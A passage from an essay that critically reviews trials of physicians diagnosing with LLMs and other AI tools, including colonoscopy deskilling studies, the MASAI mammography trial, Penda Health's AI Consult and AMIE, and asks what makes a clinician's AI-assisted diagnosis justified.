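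This is encouraging, but the traffic light may have replaced the physicians' judgement of the advice rather than improved it. A physician who rejects a recommendation because of a red light may be acting sensibly, but she is depending on three other LLMs to recognise the error. Those LLMs may well be better at spotting errors that researchers have planted than errors that ChatGPT makes by itself, which LLMs trained on similar text could share. Because the physicians got both aids together, the trial also can't show how much the benchmark figure contributed.

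### What training has changed

The most impressive result for trained physicians comes from an earlier trial by the same group, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. LUMS, the lead researchers' university in Lahore, reports that *Nature Health* has published it. The researchers trained 60 licensed physicians in Pakistan to use LLMs, then randomised them to use either GPT-4o and conventional resources or conventional resources alone. Among the 58 who finished, the group with the LLM scored 71.4% and the other group 42.6%. Both groups took roughly ten minutes per case.

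The trial is good evidence that access to the LLM helped these physicians. But it can't show that the training helped, because both groups were trained. The LLM alone also scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could consult it, so even after training they missed much of the benefit it could have given them.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that recent work points to larger benefits when physicians get training along with an LLM. This is plausible, since Sánchez reports that physicians in an earlier trial of GPT-4, who had no such training, scored 76% with the model and 74% without it. But the trial in Pakistan, whose participants were trained, differed from the earlier one in much more than training. Physicians there scored only about 43% without an LLM, so they had far more room to improve.

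None of these trials compared trained physicians with untrained ones, so none measured the effect of training. Trained physicians can gain a great deal from an LLM, and planted errors can still mislead them after 20 hours of instruction, though training may have made them harder to mislead. To find out, researchers would have to randomise the training and record each physician's answers before and after seeing the advice. They would need to measure both how often physicians adopt correct advice and how often they resist wrong advice, because a course that only made them more enthusiastic about LLMs could raise their average score while making them worse at resisting errors.

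### Loss of skill

A clinician who relies on software for years may also lose the skill she needs to check it. Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for polyps in the bowel. AI can mark possible polyps on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

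Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date of the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, and remained lower after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

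The fall was probably not due to chance, but it may not have been due to the AI. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have differed in ways that nobody recorded, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully, though the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. The detection rate with the AI on was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%, but this difference was not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the benefits of AI because using it had already weakened the skills of doctors in the comparison groups. But the figures could also fit a change in patients or workload that lowered detection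 on all days, with or without the AI.

Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may not have lost skill. They had 28 years of experience on average, and Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over a few months. They use this argument to rule out other effects of time, but it also counts against deskilling. It seems more likely that the doctors had come to expect markings on the screen and searched less actively on days when there were none. That would be a change of habit, which may be easier to reverse.

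van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, propose another interpretation, *skill reallocation*. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest. A doctor might spend less effort scanning for polyps and more on exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that people need when the AI is absent or misleading. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues called their own study hypothesis-generating.

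A later Norwegian trial tested the hypothesis and found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
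|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the AI. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors' detection rate afterwards was no better than before, so they had not learned anything lasting from using it. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed.

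This trial was larger and much longer than the Polish study, but it does not refute that study's findings. The results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The doctors also worked without AI for a whole phase, whereas those in Poland had it on some days and not on others, and this switching may be worse for concentration. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, too few to show much about them individually.

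Any loss of skill would be hard to notice while the AI is working. If the doctor with the skin software could no longer diagnose the eight cases that only she got right, her results with its help would drop only from 81 to 77, and a better version of the software could hide even that drop. Van de Sande and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately, and schedule periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off. Simulation doesn't put patients at risk, whereas switching the AI off with real patients may mean missed polyps, especially by less experienced doctors, who probably need the practice most.

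## How the division of work changes diagnosis: experiments on written cases

How well a doctor diagnoses with an AI depends on the doctor, the AI and how they share the work. She can see its suggestions before or after forming her own opinion, and she can use it to propose diagnoses or to criticise hers. Researchers have compared some of these arrangements in randomised experiments, mostly with written cases. The results also bear on a question that reliabilism leaves open, which is what has to be reliable for a belief to be justified when a clinician and an AI reach a diagnosis together.

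### What has to be reliable

Suppose a doctor suspects pneumonia, an LLM suggests a blood clot in the lungs, and after some thought she settles on the clot. One could ask how often the LLM is right, how often she is right without it, or how often doctors who use the LLM this way reach the right diagnosis.

In the earlier example, the doctor with the skin software got 73 of 100 cases right alone, the software got 85, and the doctor got 81 with its help. Reliabilism seems to favour the last figure, because it assesses the process that produced a belief, and the doctor formed hers with the software's help. Her final diagnosis has an 81% chance of being correct, which a patient could not work out from the other two figures.

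The clinician's and the AI's contributions can also be hard to separate. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much* reports on a study led by Severin Schramm of the Technical University of Munich in which an LLM worked from human readers' written descriptions of MRI scans. The LLM was more accurate when the reader was more experienced, although experienced readers gained less from its help. The accuracy of such an LLM depends on who describes the scan, so a hospital can't look up a single figure for it.

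One objection is that the pair's 81% accuracy is an average over very different situations. If the doctor and the skin software gave the same wrong answer in the seven cases they both got wrong, then they agreed in 72 cases and were right in 65 of those, or 90%. They disagreed in the other 28, and she ended up right in 16, or 57%. The 81% therefore overstates how reliable her diagnosis is when she has just overruled the software or given in to it. This is the generality problem again, and it is a good reason to measure the pair's performance separately for agreements and disagreements. Going back to the software's own accuracy would not help, because that figure is even less informative about how disagreements end.

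The objection that a pair has no beliefs is harder to answer. The doctor has the belief, and a doctor who copies excellent software belongs to a very reliable pair without contributing anything. Internalists would add that she needs grounds for thinking that pairs like hers do well, and a validation study of the software alone doesn't give her any. Pairs are also hard to test, since changing the doctor or updating the software creates a different pair. Researchers can only test a kind of doctor with a kind of tool under a fixed procedure, and hope that the result applies to particular pairs.

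The pair's record still seems the best guide to whether a final diagnosis is true. The separate records are more useful for finding out why a diagnosis was wrong or predicting what will happen if the hospital changes the software.

### Access to a chatbot

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, showed that a physician working with an AI tool can perform well short of the tool alone. In late 2023, they randomised 50 American physicians to use their usual resources, such as Google and the reference work UpToDate, with or without GPT-4. The physicians had an hour for up to six written cases, which came from real patients and had never been public. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then gave a final diagnosis and up to three next steps.

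Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 4-point loss to an 8-point gain. GPT-4 alone, using a prompt the researchers had refined, scored 92%. If a doctor's justification depended on the reliability of her tool, the physicians with GPT-4 would have been much better justified than those without it, yet their answers were hardly any better.

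The 92% is a score on a 19-point marking scheme, not the share of cases that GPT-4 diagnosed correctly. Only four of the points were for the final diagnosis and the next steps. Most of the others were for complete lists of evidence, which LLMs are good at writing. The figure also comes from only three attempts at each of the six cases, and GPT-4's lead over physicians without it could plausibly be from 2 to 30 percentage points.

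Even when GPT-4 worked "alone" and scored 92%, it relied on a good deal of human diagnostic work done before the experiment started. Doctors had questioned and examined the patients, and clinicians had then selected and summarised the findings.

### Who gives the first opinion

Goh and colleagues let physicians use the chatbot however they liked. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), a team that included several of the same researchers, then tried a fixed procedure in *From tool to teammate*. They gave the same six cases to 70 physicians and used the same marking scheme. They wrote detailed instructions for GPT-4 rather than retraining it.

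In one group, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before writing their own answers. In the other, 43 physicians first answered with conventional resources, then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its analysis and either kept or revised their answers. The system also produced a *synthesis*, a table of the candidate diagnoses that showed whether each came from the physician, the AI or both, with brief comments on the evidence for and against it. The synthesis was optional for the group that saw the AI's analysis first. Physicians could then discuss the case with the AI.

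| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% to 90%, depending on the summary used |

The 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who later got the AI's second opinion. Their rise to 82% therefore includes anything they would have gained by looking at the case again without the AI. The comparison between 75% and 85% doesn't have this problem, because sessions were randomly assigned to a procedure. That gain was about 10 points, with a plausible range of 5 to 15.

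Everett and colleagues credit the design of the collaboration, since GPT-4 alone scored about as well as it had in the earlier trial. This is plausible, but their physicians also had more experience with generative AI than those in the earlier trial, and neither trial randomised physicians between a plain chatbot and the new system.

The order made no significant difference to the total score, but the observed gap was 3 points and the trial was designed to detect a gap of 10. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 9 points higher. In the dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, by contrast, when the AI was wrong, people did worse if they saw its suggestion first. Both results would make sense if an AI is more persuasive when it goes first. That would help when the AI usually gives better answers than the physicians, as it did here, and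 hurt when it is wrong.

Getting the AI's opinion second kept the physician's opinion independent but not the AI's, although the arrangement is meant to keep both independent. The AI was instructed to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers. To see whether it did, Everett and colleagues took 29 cases from each group and counted how often the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of a physician's initial diagnoses. This happened in 48% of cases when the AI had received the physician's answers along with the case, and in 3% when it had not. The researchers added this small check afterwards and used only two of the six written cases, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance.

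An AI's agreement with a doctor's diagnosis is much weaker confirmation if the AI has already seen that diagnosis. Suppose an AI that hasn't seen the diagnosis lists it 80% of the time when it is correct and 20% when it is wrong. If the doctor was 50% sure, finding her diagnosis on the list should make her 80% sure. If the AI has seen her diagnosis and adds it in half the cases where it would otherwise have left it out, it will list 90% of her correct diagnoses and 60% of her wrong ones. Finding her diagnosis on the list should then make her only 60% sure. Almost all the physicians in the trial said that the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their own lists.

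Kempt and Nagel wanted software to respond only after the doctor had committed to a diagnosis. Agreement between doctor and software counts as evidence only if the software also gives its diagnosis before it receives the doctor's. A hospital could arrange this by first sending the AI only the case, then adding the doctor's answers for the synthesis once the AI's list of diagnoses is fixed.

### Advice that doctors left out

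*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) includes a larger experiment on what physicians do with good advice. The experiment is part of the paper's NOHARM benchmark, which is built from 100 written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, plus 1,000 variants. Physicians, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. If followed as a complete plan, an LLM's advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases.

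In April 2026, 101 generalist attending physicians each wrote plans for six of these cases: two without AI, two with a chat window to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Because each physician worked under all three conditions, in varying order, differences in skill between physicians could not easily distort the comparison. Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than without it, but lower than the leading models alone. Those who chatted with the AI sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and sending more messages did not predict a better score.

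The transcripts show that physicians often left out appropriate actions that the AI had suggested. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians' original plans and GPT-5.4's. The score balances the share of recommended actions that are appropriate against the share of appropriate actions that the plan includes. Suppose ten actions are appropriate and equally important. A doctor recommends only four of them. The AI recommends seven of the ten, including three of hers, and one inappropriate action. On a scale from 0 to 1, she scores 0.57 and the AI scores 0.78. Adding her fourth action, which the AI missed, to the AI's plan gives eight appropriate actions and one inappropriate one, which raises the score to 0.84.

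This is good evidence that physicians and the AI miss different things, so the pair could do better than either. But accepting every suggestion takes no judgement, and it works well on this benchmark partly because most of the errors are omissions. The experts rated only medical harm to the patient, so a plan lost no points for the cost of a long list of tests. The grading software also often counted an action as missing when the physician had implied it but not written it down. The plans are only indirect evidence of what a doctor believes, since a doctor can know what a patient has and still forget to arrange a follow-up.

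Wu and colleagues also had AI models review one another's plans. Review by another company's model worked better than self-review, and the gains depended on a strong model making the final review. If the same is true of people, a pair in which the weaker member always makes the final decision will waste some of the stronger member's advice. A hospital may have good reasons to let the doctor make the final decision anyway, but doing so may reduce accuracy on cases like these.

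### Rare diseases and confident mistakes

The largest benefit in these trials came from a specialised model. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe RaDaR, an open-source LLM trained on about 154,000 real and synthetic cases of rare disease. They randomised 84 physicians from 28 hospitals to diagnose five cases each, using either internet search alone or internet search with RaDaR. The 76 who finished were specialists in neurology, internal medicine or paediatrics.

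Without any help, physicians in both groups diagnosed about 12% of cases correctly. The group that then used internet search got 28.0% right, and the group that used RaDaR as well got 49.4%, a difference of 21 points (plausible range 11 to 32). Both groups took just under four minutes per case.

The physicians also rated their confidence on a five-point scale. In the search group, 27.1% of wrong diagnoses had one of the top two ratings, compared with 65.9% in the RaDaR group. RaDaR reduced the number of mistakes but made confident mistakes more common. The percentages imply that 60 of 180 diagnoses (33%) in the RaDaR group were both wrong and confident, compared with 39 of 200 (about 20%) in the search group.

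Chen and colleagues found that physicians in both groups were about equally confident of their correct diagnoses. If so, a confident diagnosis was no more likely to be right with RaDaR than without it, and the chance was at most 60% in either group. A colleague would therefore have had no more reason to believe a confident diagnosis made with RaDaR than one made without it.

The analysis of confidence was exploratory, but it shows a problem with the idea that the pair's reliability is enough to justify the physician's belief. The pair with RaDaR was clearly more reliable than a physician with a search engine, but it was still wrong half the time. Its diagnoses therefore justified ordering a confirmatory test, but not feeling sure. Reliability affects how strongly a physician should believe a diagnosis, and these physicians' confidence rose by more than their reliability justified.

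### The average effect

Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians and found an average benefit of g = 0.20. Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) reports an update covering 42 studies published up to June 2026, with a pooled effect of g = 0.22 and a plausible range from 0.18 to 0.27.

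Hedges' *g* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.22 means that the average physician with an LLM does better than about 59% of physicians without one. When Goh and colleagues planned their trial, they expected a spread of about 16 points, so an average effect would have been a gain of three or four points. Their result of 2 points, with a range from −4 to 8, is compatible with that. The trial was too small to detect the average benefit, so its main result is weak evidence that GPT-4 was useless to physicians.

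Results also vary widely around the average. In a separate meta-analysis, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled two studies that scored diagnosis and management together. The average gain was 4.9 points, but the range they predicted for a new study's result ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. They also found that clinicians with an LLM did not always do better than the LLM alone.

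Some of the variation comes from the format of the advice. In a radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians given the LLM's standard output were 5.0 points more accurate than those without advice, and those given a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate. Neither gain was statistically significant, though physicians with LLM advice did better overall. In other settings the benefit may be speed. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports on a randomised trial in which Prof. Valmed, an LLM cleared by European regulators, reduced the time per case without improving accuracy.

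A hospital therefore can't learn much from the pooled effect about how reliable its doctors will be with a particular tool. It needs a trial of a procedure close to its own.

### What written cases leave out

In a written case, somebody has already decided which facts matter. A doctor who has to gather the facts herself may never ask about a recent long flight that would have suggested a blood clot, and an AI that relies on her notes won't have that information either.

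*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an experiment that included this step. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient, an LLM that answered only what they asked. In about half the consultations, chosen at random, a second AI listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The doctors' final lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one 74.6% of the time with this help and 62.3% without it. In consultations without the AI, the doctors could not look anything up, which probably enlarged the gap. One researcher works for the company that makes the tool.

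The AI also ran during the consultations in which doctors could not see its suggestions. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis was the same wrong one in 56% of consultations where the doctor could see the suggestion and 39% of those where the doctor could not. Doctors would therefore have made many of the shared mistakes anyway. Without this comparison, researchers would have attributed them all to automation bias. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant.

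Time pressure also differs between these experiments and the clinic. Physicians in the Goh and Everett trials spent roughly ten minutes on each case, with no patients waiting and no other work to do. In the simulated consultations, the AI made visits about 11% longer. A doctor who is running late might accept the AI's first suggestion unchecked or might never open it. Some volunteers in the NOHARM experiment left the AI unused even though they had signed up for a study and had it in front of them.

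No one is hurt when a physician misdiagnoses a written case. With a real patient, she might check the AI's advice more carefully, or she might follow it because she fears having to explain later why she didn't. Experiments on written cases can't show which effect is stronger. Physicians in these experiments also usually have to answer at once, whereas in practice they can often wait a few days to see whether the patient improves.

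Finally, the cases in these experiments are much harder than most of what doctors see. Goh and colleagues left out simple cases, and every case in the RaDaR trial was a rare disease. Suppose that an AI raises doctors' accuracy from 50% to 60% on difficult cases but lowers it from 98% to 97% on easy ones, by suggesting exotic alternatives. An experiment on difficult cases would find a gain of 10 points. In a practice where 5% of 10,000 patients are difficult to diagnose, doctors would get 50 more of the difficult cases right and 95 more of the easy ones wrong. The AI might still be worth having if the difficult cases are the dangerous ones, but the experiment would not have detected the additional errors on easy cases.

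Chen and colleagues ran RaDaR on the past records of 113 patients who had turned out to have rare diseases, and let it list up to ten diseases at each visit. In 61% of the patients, it listed the right disease before any doctor had recorded a suspicion of it. Like the journal cases in the MAI-DxO study, the group included nobody with an ordinary illness, so their review could not measure false alarms.

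## Trials with real patients under clinicians' oversight

Trials in working clinics include the healthy people, interruptions and consequences that written cases leave out. Researchers can also follow the patients to find out who was really ill. A clinician had the final say in each of the trials below, so the results are evidence about how clinicians and software work together under each trial's rules.

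### One reader or two

The MASAI trial took place at four screening sites in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, or to screening with an AI system called Transpara. Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest.

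*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists saw Transpara's score on the screen from the start. For scans that scored 8 or more, Transpara also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were instructed to turn these marks on only at the end of their reading. Transpara labelled about the top 1% of scans "extra-high risk", and radiologists were supposed to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. A radiologist could also refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists.

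Transpara could not recall or clear anyone by itself, but it determined who got a second reader, so for more than nine in ten women in the AI group, one radiologist's decision could end the screening. Radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women whose scans Transpara rated extra-high risk. Recalling all of them would have added about 400 recalls to the 1,110 in the AI group, so the trial's low rate of false alarms depends on the radiologists as much as on the software.

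Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the score early to create what they call a "beneficial bias". A radiologist who sees a score of 2 knows that cancer is rare among such scans and can dismiss a borderline shadow more readily, but she should look harder at a scan that scores 10. This is a sensible use of prior probability, but it makes her reading depend on the score, so she should not count the score again as evidence of cancer.

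### Cancers found at screening and afterwards

The trial's main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which come to light after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Some of them were visible on the mammogram and the radiologists missed them, and others grew later. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, published the final results:

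| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. The plausible range ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) overstates this result by saying that the AI reduces these diagnoses by 12%.

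MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. This makes sense when the new method has some other advantage, and here radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The margin was 20% more interval cancers, or about one additional case for every 2,800 women. The AI scheme passed because the plausible range went no higher than 18% more. If the range had reached 21%, the scheme would have failed, even with fewer interval cancers in the AI group. Choosing the margin is another judgement about inductive risk, because somebody had to decide how many additional interval cancers would be acceptable in return for the saved work.

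The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it does not by itself show that the AI prevented interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Luck may account for part of the gap. The rest must be cancers that would not have been found within two years without the AI. Finding such cancers raises the measured sensitivity even if it prevents no interval cancers. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the other group did, its 338 cancers found at screening would still have given a sensitivity of 78.4%.

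Whether these women benefited depends on how their tumours would have developed if left untreated. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and finding those early could save lives. None of the additional cancers confined to the milk ducts was of the lowest grade, the kind most likely to be harmless. But the AI group also had 100 invasive cancers of the lowest grade, compared with 67 in the other group, and treating some of these may have done more harm than good. The next round of screening should help settle this, because if the AI only found cancers earlier, the AI group should then have fewer new ones than the other group.

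The way radiologists used the AI may also have changed during the trial. Sánchez reports that among the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, a ratio of 1.2. The final totals imply a ratio of about 1.6 for the remaining women. Chance could explain the difference, but Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists got used to the software and came to trust it more. If so, radiologists using the software became more reliable even though nobody had updated it.

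A radiologist in a similar programme has very good reason to believe that this scheme finds more cancers than two radiologists do without AI, with hardly any more false alarms. She can learn much less from the trial about any one woman. Of the women radiologists recalled, 30.5% in the AI group and 25.5% in the other group had cancer.

### A traffic light in the patient record

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine and often no senior colleague to consult. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 of these officers at 16 clinics to work with or without an LLM-based tool called AI Consult. The trial was *cluster-randomised*, meaning that clinicians were randomised and each patient belonged to the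 group of the clinician they saw. Randomising individual patients would have been less informative, because officers could have applied what they learned from the AI with one patient to later patients seen without it.

As an officer filled in the patient's record, AI Consult automatically sent the entries to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returned suggestions and a coloured light. Green meant no problem, yellow a minor one and red a critical one. The officer could accept, change or ignore the advice, and the patient never saw it.

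Research assistants phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days, without knowing which group each patient was in. Kenyan family physicians then judged whether treatment had failed. Failure included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment can reverse the direction of the result because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, officers with the AI saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures were more common at the clinics where officers with the AI saw most of the patients,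 the raw percentages would make the AI look worse than it was. The adjustment compares officers within the same clinic. The adjusted result was not statistically significant, so this evidence does not justify an officer's belief that AI Consult prevents treatment failures.

The evidence that AI Consult improved decisions is stronger. The physicians on the panel reviewed the records of 2,000 visits and rated how appropriate the diagnosis and the treatment plan were. The odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for each when the officer had used AI Consult. But the panel was judging written records, officers could copy the model's suggestions into them, and a fuller record can make the same decision look better. The trial also measured several things that officers did, such as diagnosing high blood pressure, recognising malnutrition and prescribing antibiotics for fever, and found no improvement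 in any of them. Some of those comparisons involved few patients, so they don't show that the decisions stayed the same, but they make the higher ratings weaker evidence of improvement.

The panel also assessed 1,000 pieces of advice that had come with a red light. It judged 918 of them to be at least mostly safe and appropriate and 42 to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought their response was unjustified in 716 cases, so it must often have objected even when officers followed the advice partly or fully.

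A red light therefore gave an officer good reason to stop and reconsider. But the review covered only red alerts, so it couldn't show how often the software showed green despite a mistake, or whether officers were right to feel reassured by green.

The reviewers attributed none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths during the study to AI Consult. This is reassuring about common harms but provides little evidence about rare ones. Agweyu and colleagues point out that their trial was not designed to show that care with the AI was as safe as care without it.

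### Why better decisions may leave outcomes unchanged

Even if AI Consult improved the officers' decisions, it would change outcomes only for patients whose recovery depends on those decisions. Most people who go to a primary care clinic have something minor, and many recover whatever the clinician decides. Others don't improve even when the clinician does everything right, because they can't afford the medicine or the disease doesn't respond to it.

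The AI may change the outcome for very few patients. Suppose treatment fails for 20 of every 1,000 patients, and a better decision at the first visit would have prevented six of these failures. An AI that corrects a third of the bad decisions would reduce the failures from 20 to 18. A trial of Penda's size would then have, on average, about 93 failures in the group without the AI and 84 in the group with it, and chance alone often produces a gap of nine. Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a much larger effect, a fall from 2% to 1%. Hospital admissions and deaths are rarer still. A trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on them, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026).

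Some benefits also take longer than 14 days to appear. Treating high blood pressure may prevent a stroke in ten years' time, but a patient who had no symptoms before the visit will probably have none two weeks later, with or without treatment.

Better care can make measured outcomes worse. The trial counted a return visit with unresolved symptoms as a failure. If the AI prompted officers to tell more patients to come back when they didn't improve, some of those visits would count as failures.

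The result for treatment failure is only weak evidence against the belief that AI Consult improved decisions, but the reasons it is weak are not evidence that AI Consult helped patients. The belief that decisions improved has to rest on the panel's ratings.

### Time saved

Improving one step in a diagnostic process can also fail to improve the overall result. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues tested whether AI could speed up the diagnosis of lung cancer at five English hospital trusts. They randomised days instead of patients. On some days, the software assessed each chest X-ray immediately and moved abnormal ones up the radiologists' list. On the others, radiologists had the AI's output only when they reviewed the X-ray, according to the trial's entry in the ISRCTN registry. Because radiologists had the output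 on all days, the trial can show the effect of getting it earlier, but not whether the software helps them recognise cancer.

University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* reports that the median time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34. But Patient Safety Learning's *AI found to not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* reports that the median wait for a diagnosis hardly changed among the 558 patients with lung cancer, at 44 days with early AI and 46 days without it, because patients still had to wait for CT scans and clinic appointments. The 13 hours saved were only about 1% of the 46-day wait. A radiologist who correctly believed that the software brought urgent X-rays to her sooner could still be wrong to infer that patients would start treatment sooner.

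The trial of Prof. Valmed, the certified LLM mentioned earlier, used written cases instead of real patients. Kremer, Knitza and colleagues gave 82 physicians in Germany and Norway three cases of rare rheumatic disease. MedPage Today reports that physicians with Prof. Valmed took an average of 94 seconds per case and named the right disease first 33.3% of the time. Those without it, who could use any resource except LLMs, took 206 seconds and were right 35.0% of the time.

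Saving nearly two minutes per case with no loss of accuracy would help a busy clinic, although three cases are too few to show that accuracy would hold up for other diseases. The physicians' confidence is more worrying. After they consulted Prof. Valmed, their average confidence in their answers rose from 39% to 57%, while their accuracy rose from 22% to 33%, so the gap grew from 17 points to 24. The control group showed the same pattern, and Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports no significant difference in confidence between the groups. Looking something up seems to have made physicians surer than they should have been, whatever they used. Those with Prof. Valmed reached that level of confidence in half the time, and they had no patient to examine, which might have changed their minds.

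### An AI interview before the appointment

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) let an LLM talk to patients directly. A hundred adults with urgent but non-emergency appointments at a Boston clinic had a text conversation with AMIE, a Google system that asks about symptoms and then suggests possible diagnoses. Up to five days later, they saw their own clinicians, who had already received the conversation and a summary and who made all the decisions.

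A physician watched every conversation live through a shared screen, out of the patient's sight, and had to step in if anyone was at risk of harm, the conversation distressed the patient, AMIE's advice could be dangerous, or the patient wanted to stop. Afterwards the physician talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes. No physician had to stop a conversation, but physicians added something on three occasions: further questions to rule out an emergency, an explanation of when to seek emergency care, and a correction of AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come.

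No stops in 100 conversations is compatible with a true rate of nearly 4%, which would mean many dangerous conversations in a large health system. The result also applies only to AMIE with a physician watching and another appointment to follow. It doesn't show what would happen without the physician, whose removal is presumably what would make such a system affordable.

Eight weeks after the appointments, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's suggestions worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included that diagnosis for 88 of 98 patients (90%), and its first suggestion was right for 55 (56%). As with o1-preview, there is more reason to believe that the list contains the right diagnosis than that the first suggestion is right.

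These figures may overstate AMIE's accuracy, because the diagnoses used to score it were not fully independent of its output. For 52 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, and the records contained only what a clinician had thought most likely. Many of the clinicians had read AMIE's list before they decided. If AMIE suggested a muscle strain and the clinician agreed partly for that reason, "muscle strain" would later count as the correct answer. Hiding AMIE's output from the physicians who reviewed the records does not remove this influence. AMIE's accuracy remained high for the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed, though it tended to be lower than for the others.

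The study had no control group, so it can't show whether the conversations improved diagnosis. Most clinicians who answered the survey found them useful, but 16 of 60 responses came from clinicians who hadn't had a chance to read the conversation or the summary before the appointment. Physicians who compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the clinicians', without knowing which were which, rated the diagnoses about equally good but the clinicians' plans more practical and better value for money.

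### Process, accuracy and outcomes

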